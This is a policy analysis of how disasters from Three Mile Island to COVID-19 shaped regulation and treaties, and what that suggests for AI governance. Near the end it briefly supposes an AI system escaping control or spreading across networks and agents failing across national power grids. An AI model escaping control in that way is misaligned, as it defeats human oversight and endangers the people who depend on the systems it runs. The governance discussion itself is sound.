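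On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but the control room instruments indicated that it had closed. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, reports that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, with no detectable health effects.

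The reforms after the Three Mile Island accident were very large for an accident that hurt nobody. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its requirements for equipment, operator training and emergency plans. It also stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and opened a 24-hour operations centre. Most of these changes required no major new law, because the NRC already had the power to write rules for reactors.

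The industry also began to inspect itself. In October 1979, a presidential commission recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence. Utilities formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. INPO sends experienced operators to examine each other's plants and presses the weak ones to improve. Utilities accepted this because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, a motive the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* also identifies.

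Reactors did become safer. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports that events with serious safety implications fell from almost 2.5 per plant in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007, and that automatic emergency shutdowns fell from over 500 a year to about 50. However, the NRC has an interest in showing that its reforms worked, and its figures start six years after the accident. They cannot show how much safer reactors were than before 1979, or how much of the improvement came from the NRC's rules rather than from INPO, Chernobyl or experience.

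Regulation was also rising before the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC's programme of resident inspectors dates from 1977. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of influential events compiled by a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes that the accident reinforced a tightening that had already begun. It also notes that utilities had already cancelled many planned reactors. The accident still had a considerable effect, because it sped up and redirected the change.

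### Two oil spills

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill led to a stronger law than the larger *Deepwater Horizon* spill did. In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound. The spill killed no people directly, but it killed huge numbers of seabirds and otters and ruined a fishery. In April 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico, and a BP well leaked for 87 days, releasing more than ten times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*.

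Congress had been arguing about oil spill liability since the mid-1970s, mainly over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, further tanker spills off Rhode Island, Delaware, California and Texas kept the subject in the news. Both houses passed the final version of the Oil Pollution Act with no votes against, and President George H. W. Bush signed it in August 1990, 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

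The act phased in double hulls for tankers, so that a breach of the outer hull would not necessarily spill the cargo. It also required companies to plan for large spills, raised their liability, and let states keep tougher rules. According to AI Impacts, the act also banned some tankers from Prince William Sound. AI Impacts thinks the spill had little to do with the rise in public concern about climate change in the same period.

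Tankers have spilled much less oil since then, but the decline began earlier. ITOPF, a spill-response organisation funded by tanker owners, counted about 25 large spills a year worldwide in the 1970s, about 9 in the 1980s, about 8 in the 1990s and about 3 in the 2000s. The act probably helped, especially once double hulls became common, but comparing the years just before it with the years just after would overstate its effect.

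The act also prepared the country better for another *Exxon Valdez* than for a blowout at an offshore well. It normally capped an offshore well operator's liability for damages at $75 million, on top of clean-up costs, and that cap still applied in 2010. BP agreed to pay more, but a smaller company might not have been able to.

After *Deepwater Horizon*, the House voted 209 to 193 in July 2010 for a bill that would have removed the limit and tightened drilling safety. The Senate never voted on it. Senators from the Gulf states were by then fighting to end the government's temporary ban on deepwater drilling, which was putting their voters out of work, and in November the Democrats lost the House. Congress again found it easier to pass relief than prevention. The main law it eventually passed in response, in 2012, sent most of the water pollution fines to the Gulf states for restoration and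 economic recovery.

The executive branch did more. The Interior Department broke up the agency that had both collected oil revenue and regulated drilling. The department issued new rules on well design and safety management within six months, and a fuller rule on well control in 2016. A later administration loosened parts of that rule in 2019, which it could do without Congress's approval.

The presidential commission on the spill also considered recommending a body like INPO for the oil industry, in addition to strong federal regulation, according to its co-chairman William Reilly (Claims Journal, 2010). The industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but put it under its own lobbying organisation, the American Petroleum Institute. The commission had warned against giving the institute that role.

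### Two software failures

In 2017, attackers stole personal data on about 147 million people from Equifax, an American company that keeps credit records. They used a flaw in web software for which a fix had been available for two months. Equifax was clearly at fault and unpopular, and most of the victims had never chosen to do business with it.

Congress held angry hearings. In October 2017, weeks after Equifax disclosed the breach, Congress cancelled a rule that would have made it easier for customers to sue financial companies as a group. In May 2018, it required credit bureaus to let people freeze their credit files for free. The requirement helped consumers, because a freeze makes it harder for a thief to borrow in somebody else's name, but it did nothing to make companies protect the data. It was a small part of a law that mostly loosened banking rules.

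Legislators had proposed bills on data security and breach notification for more than a decade before the Equifax breach, but they still disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws and whether victims should be able to sue. The breach made the subject more urgent but did not narrow these disagreements. In 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities.

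The other failure was an accident. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The cause was public within hours, and the company apologised. A House subcommittee questioned one of its executives that September. Over the following year, Congress passed no law on how companies test or release such updates, and no well-known bill on the subject had been pending when the crash happened. CrowdStrike changed its release process, and Delta Air Lines sued the company.

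Despite these two cases, software incidents can lead to regulation. In May 2021, criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which then shut down a major fuel pipeline for several days. Within three weeks, the federal agency responsible for pipeline security required important pipeline companies to report cyberattacks. Reporting had previously been voluntary. Like the NRC after Three Mile Island, the agency already had the legal authority to impose the new rule.

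### What separated strong responses from weak ones

| Event | Harm | Already proposed | Time to response | Main requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moselle*, 1838 | 151 deaths | Bill through the Senate | Under 3 months | Boiler inspections without standards | No measurable effect |
| Steamboat explosions, 1851–52 | Over 700 deaths | Reforms of the 1838 act | Months | Yearly pressure tests, licensed engineers | Explosions well below the earlier trend |
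| Elixir sulfanilamide, 1937 | Over 100 deaths | Bill from 1933 | About 8 months | Evidence of safety before sale | Helped keep thalidomide off the US market |
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Over 10,000 birth defects worldwide, 17 reported from US trials | Kefauver's bill | 3 months after US publicity | Proof that drugs work, active approval | Stricter testing, far fewer new drugs |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No detectable injuries | Some tightening under way | 9 months to INPO, years for all the rules | Training, resident inspectors, emergency plans | Safer reactors, cause partly uncertain |
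| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | 11 million gallons of oil | Liability bills since the 1970s | 17 months | Double hulls, spill plans, more liability | Fewer tanker spills, on a falling trend |
| *Deepwater Horizon*, 2010 | 11 deaths, over 10 times as much oil | Partial; main bill failed | 6 months for agency rules, no major safety statute | Well design, safety management | Uncertain, as large blowouts are rare |
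| Equifax, 2017 | Data on 147 million people | Data security bills, still disputed | About 8 months, for a narrow law | Free credit freezes | Helps individuals, no new security duty |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers down | No prominent bill | No law in the following year | None | Voluntary changes |

The number of deaths predicts the response poorly. *Deepwater Horizon* killed 11 people and Three Mile Island killed nobody, yet the nuclear reforms went much further. Of the four events in the table that killed nobody directly, two brought strong rules and two did not. The *Moselle* killed more people than the elixir, but the law that followed the steamboat disaster failed.

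The table leaves out the steamboat *Sultana*, whose boilers exploded on the Mississippi in April 1865, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. It remains the deadliest maritime disaster in American history. Newspapers were full of President Lincoln's assassination, and Congress did not overhaul steamboat safety until 1871.

Identifiable victims help explain why some smaller disasters had more influence. A woman whose daughter Joan died from the elixir described the death in a letter to President Roosevelt and begged him to stop the sale of such drugs. Photographs of children harmed by thalidomide had a similar effect. The harm to Equifax's 147 million victims was mostly worry about what might happen later. Three Mile Island had no identifiable victims, but fear for the people living nearby seems to have been enough to make it influential.

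A clear culprit predicts new legislation less well than one might expect, because BP, Equifax and CrowdStrike were all obvious culprits. Legislation may even be less likely when one company is plainly to blame. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and paid tens of billions of dollars in fines, damages and clean-up costs, so people could feel that somebody had answered for the spill. Massengill, by contrast, had sold poison without breaking any law on drug safety, so prosecutors could do little and the need for a new law was obvious. This explanation fits the cases, but there are too few of them to test it.

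The presence of a ready bill is a better predictor of new legislation, as Kingdon's theory implies, provided that the main disagreements over the bill have been settled. The drug bill of 1938 had been through years of bargaining, and the remaining disagreements were small enough to settle quickly. Data security bills had been around for just as long in 2017, but the parties still disagreed about the main provisions. A ready bill can also be a bad one, as in 1838, when a steamboat bill was well advanced by the time the *Moselle* exploded and the House approved inspections that did not work. An agency that already has broad powers can act without a new bill, as the NRC and the pipeline regulator did.

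Industry also made a difference. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) contrasts the familiar account, in which public anger after a tragedy forces officials to regulate, with capture theory, in which industries shape regulation for their own benefit. The 1852 steamboat act partly fits both, since hundreds of people had just died and western owners wanted someone else to pay for inspections. Nuclear utilities feared each other's mistakes. In 2010, by contrast, the oil industry had powerful allies in the Gulf states, where even people harmed by the spill often depended on drilling for work.

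An alternative explanation is that American parties may have become too hostile to each other to legislate after disasters. Every strong response in the table dates from 1990 or earlier, and every weak one since the *Moselle* dates from 2010 or later. The unanimous vote of 1990 and the narrow House vote of 2010 are also consistent with this.

It cannot be the whole explanation, because Congress has passed strong safety laws since then. After a commuter plane crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, the victims' families lobbied persistently. In the summer of 2010, around the time that the oil spill bill stalled in the Senate, Congress greatly increased the flying experience required of airline pilots. It acted again after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down while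 the pilots tried to pull it up. A law of December 2020 required manufacturers to disclose more about such software to the regulator and tightened supervision of the company employees who certify aircraft. Congress can still respond to disasters, even software failures, under the conditions that existed in aviation: an established regulator, organised victims' families, and passengers who could easily imagine being on the next plane.

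### How people use these cases to argue about AI

People who want the government to approve frontier AI models before release often call for "an FDA for AI", and they cite the elixir and thalidomide. Both cases are evidence that a disaster can rescue a stalled bill. The elixir case is also evidence that the resulting law can prevent a later disaster, since that law gave Kelsey the power to hold back thalidomide. The United States suffered much less from thalidomide than West Germany did because it had already passed the law, which makes thalidomide a better argument for regulating early than for waiting.

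In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter, who has studied the FDA for decades, and Carson Ezell identify several ways that drug regulation fits AI poorly, including the difficulty of defining the product. A drug is a fixed chemical, whereas companies can alter an AI model after its release or build it into many different systems. The 1938 law is evidence that Congress will adopt approval rules after a tragedy, but not that the same rules would work on AI.

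Supporters of self-regulation often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The evidence suggests that INPO succeeded, but it depended on conditions that AI companies may not share. In 1979, most American utilities were local monopolies, so they lost no customers by showing each other how to run reactors safely. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. INPO also had the support of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut down a plant that ignored INPO's advice. Oil companies competed more than utilities did, had a weak regulator before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, and put their safety body under a lobbying group. An AI safety body could easily turn out more like the oil industry's.

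Opponents of strict AI rules cite nuclear power as an example of overregulation. Marc Andreessen, a prominent technology investor, complained in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that excessive caution had prevented almost all civilian nuclear power. Three Mile Island supports the fear that an accident can lead to rules out of proportion to the harm it caused. It is weaker evidence that one accident can stop a technology, because many American reactor projects had already failed. The later harm from restricting nuclear power is a real objection, but its extent depends on which energy sources were used in place of the missing reactors.

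AI Impacts lists the *Exxon Valdez* among events that activists have used to win policy changes. The case supports the view that advocates should settle the details of a law before a disaster. It gives less reason to hope that a moderate AI disaster will bring protection against a different and larger one, because Congress made tankers safer but left a low limit on liability for wells. A law written for power grids after an AI blackout could leave a similar gap.

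The Equifax and CrowdStrike cases suggest that huge disruption with no visible deaths may lead to hearings and lawsuits but little new law. This is narrower than the conclusion pessimists draw from them, that governments will also do little after AI disasters. Pessimists sometimes cite *Deepwater Horizon* too, but it supports them only if the response has to come from Congress. Regulators made substantial changes after that disaster, though a later government could undo some of them. In a country where no agency has comparable powers over AI developers, similar changes after an AI disaster would have to wait for the legislature.

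The steamboat case comes up less often, although both sides could use it. People who distrust regulation can point to the decades of improvement before any effective law, and people who favour it can point to the sharp fall after 1852. The act of 1838 failed and Congress took fourteen years to replace it, which is a reason not to count the first AI law after a disaster as a success.

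## International agreements after disasters

A legislature can impose a law on companies in its own country, but a treaty binds only states that consent to it. After diplomats agree on a text and their governments sign it, most governments must ratify it at home before it binds them, and it usually takes effect only after a set number have done so. A disaster can speed up negotiations without speeding up ratification, so years can pass between the signing of a treaty and the day it takes effect.

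### The *Titanic* and the 1914 convention

The *Titanic* had lifeboats for roughly half of those on board when it sank in April 1912, killing about 1,500 people. The *Californian* was only a few miles away, but its only radio operator had gone off duty for the night (Hersey, *All Stations—Distress*, 2012). A 1906 treaty already regulated ships' radio and had adopted the SOS signal, but it did not generally require ships to monitor the radio around the clock. No international body was responsible for the safety of ships.

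The German Emperor proposed a conference, and delegates from 13 countries signed a convention in London on 20 January 1914, 21 months after the Titanic sank. The convention required passenger ships to have room in boats or on rafts for everyone aboard, and large, fast ones to keep a continuous radio watch. The United States would run an ice patrol in the North Atlantic. According to The Spectator (1914), these rules went further than British expert committees had recommended since the disaster. Ships that complied would receive an international certificate, and the magazine expected companies without certificates to go out of business. Shipping lines that followed the rules therefore had less reason to fear that rivals would undercut them by ignoring safety.

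The Spectator also assumed that ratification was certain. The First World War began that summer, and only Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden ratified the convention, according to the National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*. Britain reserved the right to postpone enforcing parts of it until the war ended. Official sources disagree on whether the convention took effect. The UK Parliament's treaty record, *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, gives a starting date of 1 July 1915, but *History of life-saving appliances requirements*, from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, states that the war prevented the convention from taking effect.

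The British record lists an American signature on the convention but no ratification. The US Senate had approved the convention in December 1914, on condition that the United States could set higher standards for foreign ships as well as its own, the Lyttelton Times reported in *Safety at Sea* (1914). American seamen wanted the Senate to reject it, and their petition, *Safety of life. Welfare of American seamen*, asked Congress to pass the seamen's own bill instead, which became law in 1915.

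Several countries nevertheless wrote the convention's rules into national law. According to Ships and Ports' *The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, 18 countries attended a second conference in 1929, and its convention took effect in 1933, 21 years after the Titanic sank. The current version dates from 1974. IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974* describes its faster amendment procedure, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. The ice patrol still operates, and the U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center lists 17 governments that were paying for it in 2007.

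### From Hiroshima to the test ban

The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed well over 100,000 people and showed how destructive the new weapon was. In January 1946, the newly founded United Nations set up a commission to propose controls. American officials drafted a plan for an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan that June, added a provision that no state could veto the punishment of violators.

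Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once international controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent, and no agreement followed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

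Zaidi and Dafoe, in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied this period for lessons about other dangerous technologies. They found that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical", and they thought secrecy probably made cooperation harder. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, rejects as too simple the popular story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The first international nuclear authority, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), opened in 1957, more than a decade after the bombing. President Eisenhower proposed it to limit the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear technology respectable and to shape the new world order.

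On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, in a test called Castle Bravo, and it exploded with more than twice the expected force. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. The cause was obvious and the harm crossed borders. Tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against the bomb, and within weeks of the test India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The nuclear powers kept testing and began formal treaty talks only in 1958. Those talks stalled over how many inspectors the Soviet Union would admit to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or underground tests.

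The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a near miss that could have become a nuclear war, led to agreements much sooner. During the crisis, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. Eight months later, in June 1963, their governments agreed to set up a hotline. In August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, a binding ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It took effect that October.

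Negotiators finished the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks, partly because a draft already existed. The United States and Britain had proposed a similar ban in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, but the Soviet Union had rejected it. Because the treaty left out underground tests, the two sides no longer had to agree on inspectors. France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. Most nuclear tests in history took place after the treaty, nearly all of them underground.

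The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, treats the hotline and the test ban as the groundwork for wider agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first limits on American and Soviet missiles in 1972. This is plausible because each agreement gave the two governments practice in dealing with each other. But the later treaties also had other causes, such as China's first bomb in 1964.

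### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Soviet government admitted to the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. According to IAEA records, government experts worked from draft agreements after a decision by the agency's board on 21 May. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the agency's members adopted two binding conventions on nuclear accidents. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed at once, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

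The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986, text from the Centre for International Law) applies when an accident may send a significant amount of radioactive material into another country. The state where the accident happens must notify the countries at risk "forthwith" and supply data such as the time, place and cause of the accident and the likely spread of the material. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) sets terms for emergency help, including legal immunity for foreign rescue workers.

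Neither convention has rules about how to design a reactor, how to train its operators or when to close a dangerous one. The three surviving reactors at Chernobyl went back into service, the last of them until December 2000. The notification convention also lets a state insist that others keep its information confidential and opt out of binding arbitration. The head of the Soviet delegation, Boris Shcherbina, blamed the delay in April on a failure to grasp the scale of the accident. If he was telling the truth, it is unclear whether the new duty to notify would have made any difference.

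The notification convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect and did so on 27 October 1986. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Nearly every country with nuclear plants belongs to it.

The drafters could work quickly because they could draw heavily on voluntary rules that experts from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had written at the IAEA in 1984. The IAEA published these rules as *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). They covered cross-border releases of "radiological safety significance". The convention uses the same phrase, and much of its list of required information resembles the guidelines.

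Wilkinson and colleagues write that Chernobyl forced states to accept binding conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. But experts from both blocs had agreed on most of the content two years earlier, in the form of guidelines, so the disaster seems only to have persuaded governments to make it compulsory. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, thought that change was important. When reporters asked him what the convention would have changed in April, when the accident happened, he answered that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

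Governments put off the more demanding proposals. Several countries wanted to include accidents with nuclear weapons, and the Netherlands wanted states to report any accident that required emergency measures outside the plant. The conference referred these ideas to the IAEA's board. Blix said the agency would consider mandatory safety standards, but governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), eight years after the accident. It requires each member to have a regulator and to defend its safety record before the others, but sets no technical limits. Plant operators moved somewhat faster, and in 1989 they founded a worldwide association modelled on INPO, the American industry's inspection body.

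Fukushima is the only other nuclear accident to reach the top of the international severity scale. In March 2011, a tsunami cut off power to the Japanese plant, and three reactors melted down. Six months later, the IAEA's members endorsed a non-binding action plan under which states would reassess their plants and invite outside reviewers. Switzerland then proposed an amendment to the 1994 convention that would have required safer designs. The United States, Russia and other states opposed it, and in 2015 the parties settled for a declaration.

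Other countries received little contamination from Fukushima, and the 1986 treaties already covered notification. A new treaty would have had to cover the reactors themselves, which would have meant expensive changes at existing plants. The European Union, which can make binding rules for its members, did tighten its nuclear safety rules in 2014.

### The ozone hole

The strongest agreement of the period followed a scientific discovery. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. The UN Environment Programme organised research and negotiations. These led to a convention in March 1985 that committed states to cooperate but set no limits on CFCs. That May, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning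 sharply each spring.

In September 1987, 28 months after the report, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It took effect in 1989 and required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. China and India joined only in the early 1990s, after richer states had created a fund to help pay for the move away from CFCs. Every country eventually ratified the protocol. According to The Option Space, ozone-depleting substances have fallen by 98 per cent since 1990.

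In 1986, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said that substitutes might be about five years away and that it needed regulation to make them worth developing. The Option Space therefore overstates DuPont's readiness when it says the company already had profitable substitutes. Still, DuPont expected to sell the replacements, so it had less reason to fight the treaty than a firm that would have lost its market.

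When the Montreal Protocol was signed, no one yet knew for certain what had caused the ozone hole. Research flights had tied it to CFCs, but their results came out two weeks after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down the hole's influence on the talks, which had relied on the older theory of gradual ozone loss. If he was right, the treaty owed less to this warning than people usually assume, though the hole probably made the public more willing to support it.

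### SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) killed nearly 800 people in 2003, and governments contained it within months. In 2005, the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a thorough revision of its International Health Regulations, which require states to report dangerous outbreaks. The revised regulations took effect in 2007 and bind WHO's members, who include nearly every country, although The Option Space groups SARS with the warnings that led to no binding agreement. WHO had begun the revision in 1995, so SARS was another disaster that led governments to finish work already under way.

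The Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 killed more than 11,000 people, almost all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Critics blamed WHO for declaring an emergency too late. The organisation created an emergencies programme and a fund for rapid responses, but states accepted no new binding duties, and the countries that suffered most had little power to demand them.

COVID-19 killed at least 7 million people by official counts. In December 2021, nearly two years after WHO declared an emergency, its members agreed to negotiate a treaty. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but as of December 2026 it does not yet bind any country. States cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Governments also amended the International Health Regulations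 in 2024, although the United States later rejected the amendments.

The annex is supposed to set the terms under which countries quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and, in return, get access to the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing which pathogens to cover and which laboratories and databases would take part, as Ramakrishnan reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). Some delegations told him there was no reason to rush. One of the agreement's architects took the opposite view that month in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

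Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had helped lead the original negotiations, returned to help lead the talks on the annex in November (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). After two more weeks of meetings, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both halves of the exchange (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new target is the May 2027 assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The United States has left WHO and is not part of the process.

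### Five conditions for an agreement

The Option Space compared several of these cases to find out when a warning shot leads to an international agreement. It concluded that an agreement is more likely when five conditions already hold:

- An established institution has the expertise and standing to bring states together and draft a treaty.
- The evidence of what caused the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders, so that several countries have a direct stake.
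- The main governments' interests align well enough to overcome their rivalry.
- A technical or legal solution is available.

Applying these conditions takes judgement, and a reader could reasonably change several of the scores below.

| Event | Institution | Attribution | Cross-border harm | Alignment | Solution | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, 1912 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the war | Yes | Binding text in 21 months, few ratifications |
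| Hiroshima, 1945 | Partly | Yes | Feared | No | Partly | None |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | None for nine years |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Partly | Yes | Feared | Yes | Yes | Hotline in 8 months, test ban in under 10 |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Partly | Feared | Mostly | Partly | Binding cuts in 28 months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two binding conventions in 5 months |
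| SARS, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding regulations in 2 years |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Partly | Voluntary plan in 6 months |
| Ebola, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Regional | No | Partly | No new binding duties |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Text after 5 years, not in force |

Chernobyl and SARS met all five conditions, and both led to binding agreements fairly quickly. But the other cases show that the conditions are not equally informative. Attribution was clear even in most of the failures. A capable institution existed before Fukushima, Ebola and COVID-19, and the results were still weak or slow. The test ban shows that states can reach an agreement without a strong institution if they want the agreement badly enough.

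Political alignment is the only factor that consistently separates the successes from the failures, but this explanation is partly circular because people usually judge that governments' interests were aligned from the fact that they later agreed. In early 1985, few observers would have predicted that the Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation, would press for a strong ozone treaty.

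Whether governments align also depends on what a treaty requires. In 1986, governments accepted a duty to report reactor accidents, but not accidents involving nuclear weapons. In 1963, the Soviet Union accepted a ban on atmospheric tests, but not the inspections that a complete ban would have needed. Asking whether a disaster leads to an agreement can therefore be misleading if the question doesn't specify which agreement.

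A more basic problem is that The Option Space derived its conditions from the same few cases that appear to confirm them. It chose well-documented cases that people often cite in debates about AI, and it calls the result a rough map rather than a predictive model. With ten events and five conditions, some combination that fits is easy to find. A fair test would require scoring new events before looking at their outcomes. The *Titanic* and Castle Bravo were not among the study's cases and fit reasonably well, but their outcomes were known long before anyone scored them.

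Wilkinson and colleagues describe two crises that partly test the five conditions. One was the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, which infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. A software fix already existed, and governments later attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea. Yet it led to little international governance, which Wilkinson and colleagues put down to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction. The outcome also fits the five conditions, since North Korea was unlikely to cooperate.

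The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies and led to one of the more successful cases of coordination after a disaster. National regulators agreed on common rules, called Basel III, for how much capital banks must hold, and each country applied them through its own law. Most large financial centres follow the rules, including the United States and China. Because Basel III is not a treaty, counting only treaties would miss this case.

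### The conditions applied to AI in 2026

AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a network of government AI safety institutes from ten countries and the European Union. The institutes can test models and share technical findings, but the paper does not list China as a member. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a forum for discussing its governance. Neither the network nor the UN bodies combine technical staff, treaty drafters and long-standing membership by the rival powers, as the IAEA does.

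The cause of an AI disaster could be clearly established, but this is less likely than it was for Chernobyl. Other countries could detect Chernobyl's fallout themselves and trace it to a Soviet reactor. After an AI disaster, the company that built the model might hold most of the evidence, and The Option Space notes that investigators could disagree over whether to blame the model, the people who deployed it or an attacker. A rival government would have little reason to trust records it could not inspect. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows how such suspicion can damage cooperation.

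Other governments might treat the ten-day January blackout as one country's failure, much as they treated Three Mile Island. But if copies of the same AI agent ran power grids in six countries and all failed together, each country would have victims. Wilkinson and colleagues think economic or infrastructure crises offer the best chance of comprehensive rules when they hurt all the major powers alike. They also think narrow, technical crises can be easier to coordinate on than broad disruption, because experts can lead the response. A disaster could well suit neither route, because it is too narrow to interest heads of government or too broad for experts to handle quietly.

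Political alignment looks like the weakest condition, given the American and Chinese objections to a treaty that Wilkinson and colleagues describe. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology without a ready substitute. The cases here do not contradict this finding, since underground tests replaced atmospheric ones and new chemicals replaced CFCs. Frontier AI has no obvious comparable substitute, although governments might accept narrower systems for some tasks. Voluntary initiatives do not make up for the lack of a treaty. The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call on AI safety in November 2026, and the UN Secretary-General's appeal that month for a global framework was not binding.

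A disaster could lead the United States and China to work together. The United States and the Soviet Union were no friendlier in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, than the United States and China are now, and ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* cites the missile agreements of the 1970s as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate. But the missile crisis frightened both governments at the same time and about the same thing. An AI disaster in one country could instead lead the other to believe it was winning.

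Researchers and campaigners have already proposed international agreements on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty, a plan for introducing it in stages and methods for locating AI chips. Belfield proposes bodies modelled on the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Rufo Guerreschi's coalition wants to succeed where the Baruch Plan failed. Experts from the rival governments helped write the 1984 nuclear guidelines, which gave the guidelines a big advantage over these proposals. The AI proposals would also require much more than the guidelines did, and nobody has yet shown that inspectors could check compliance without exposing state and company secrets.

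If an AI disaster quickly led to a treaty, the nuclear precedent suggests that it would cover notification and assistance. States might have to warn each other when an AI system escaped control or spread through networks across borders, keep contact points open day and night, and lend experts to a country under attack. Such a treaty might pass because governments could agree to it without slowing down their own companies, and it could limit the damage from the next incident. But it would not limit frontier AI, so by itself it would do little to prevent a larger catastrophe that developed too fast for a warning to help.

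A modest first treaty can be strengthened later. The Montreal Protocol required regular reviews of the science, and in 1990, less than three years after adopting it, the parties agreed to replace the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out. The nuclear conventions had no comparable procedure for adding limits on reactors. An AI notification treaty would be more likely to be strengthened if it had scheduled reviews and a fast amendment procedure, provided that the major AI powers had joined it and the larger danger was still some years away.

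## Whether a disaster is needed, and what preparation changes

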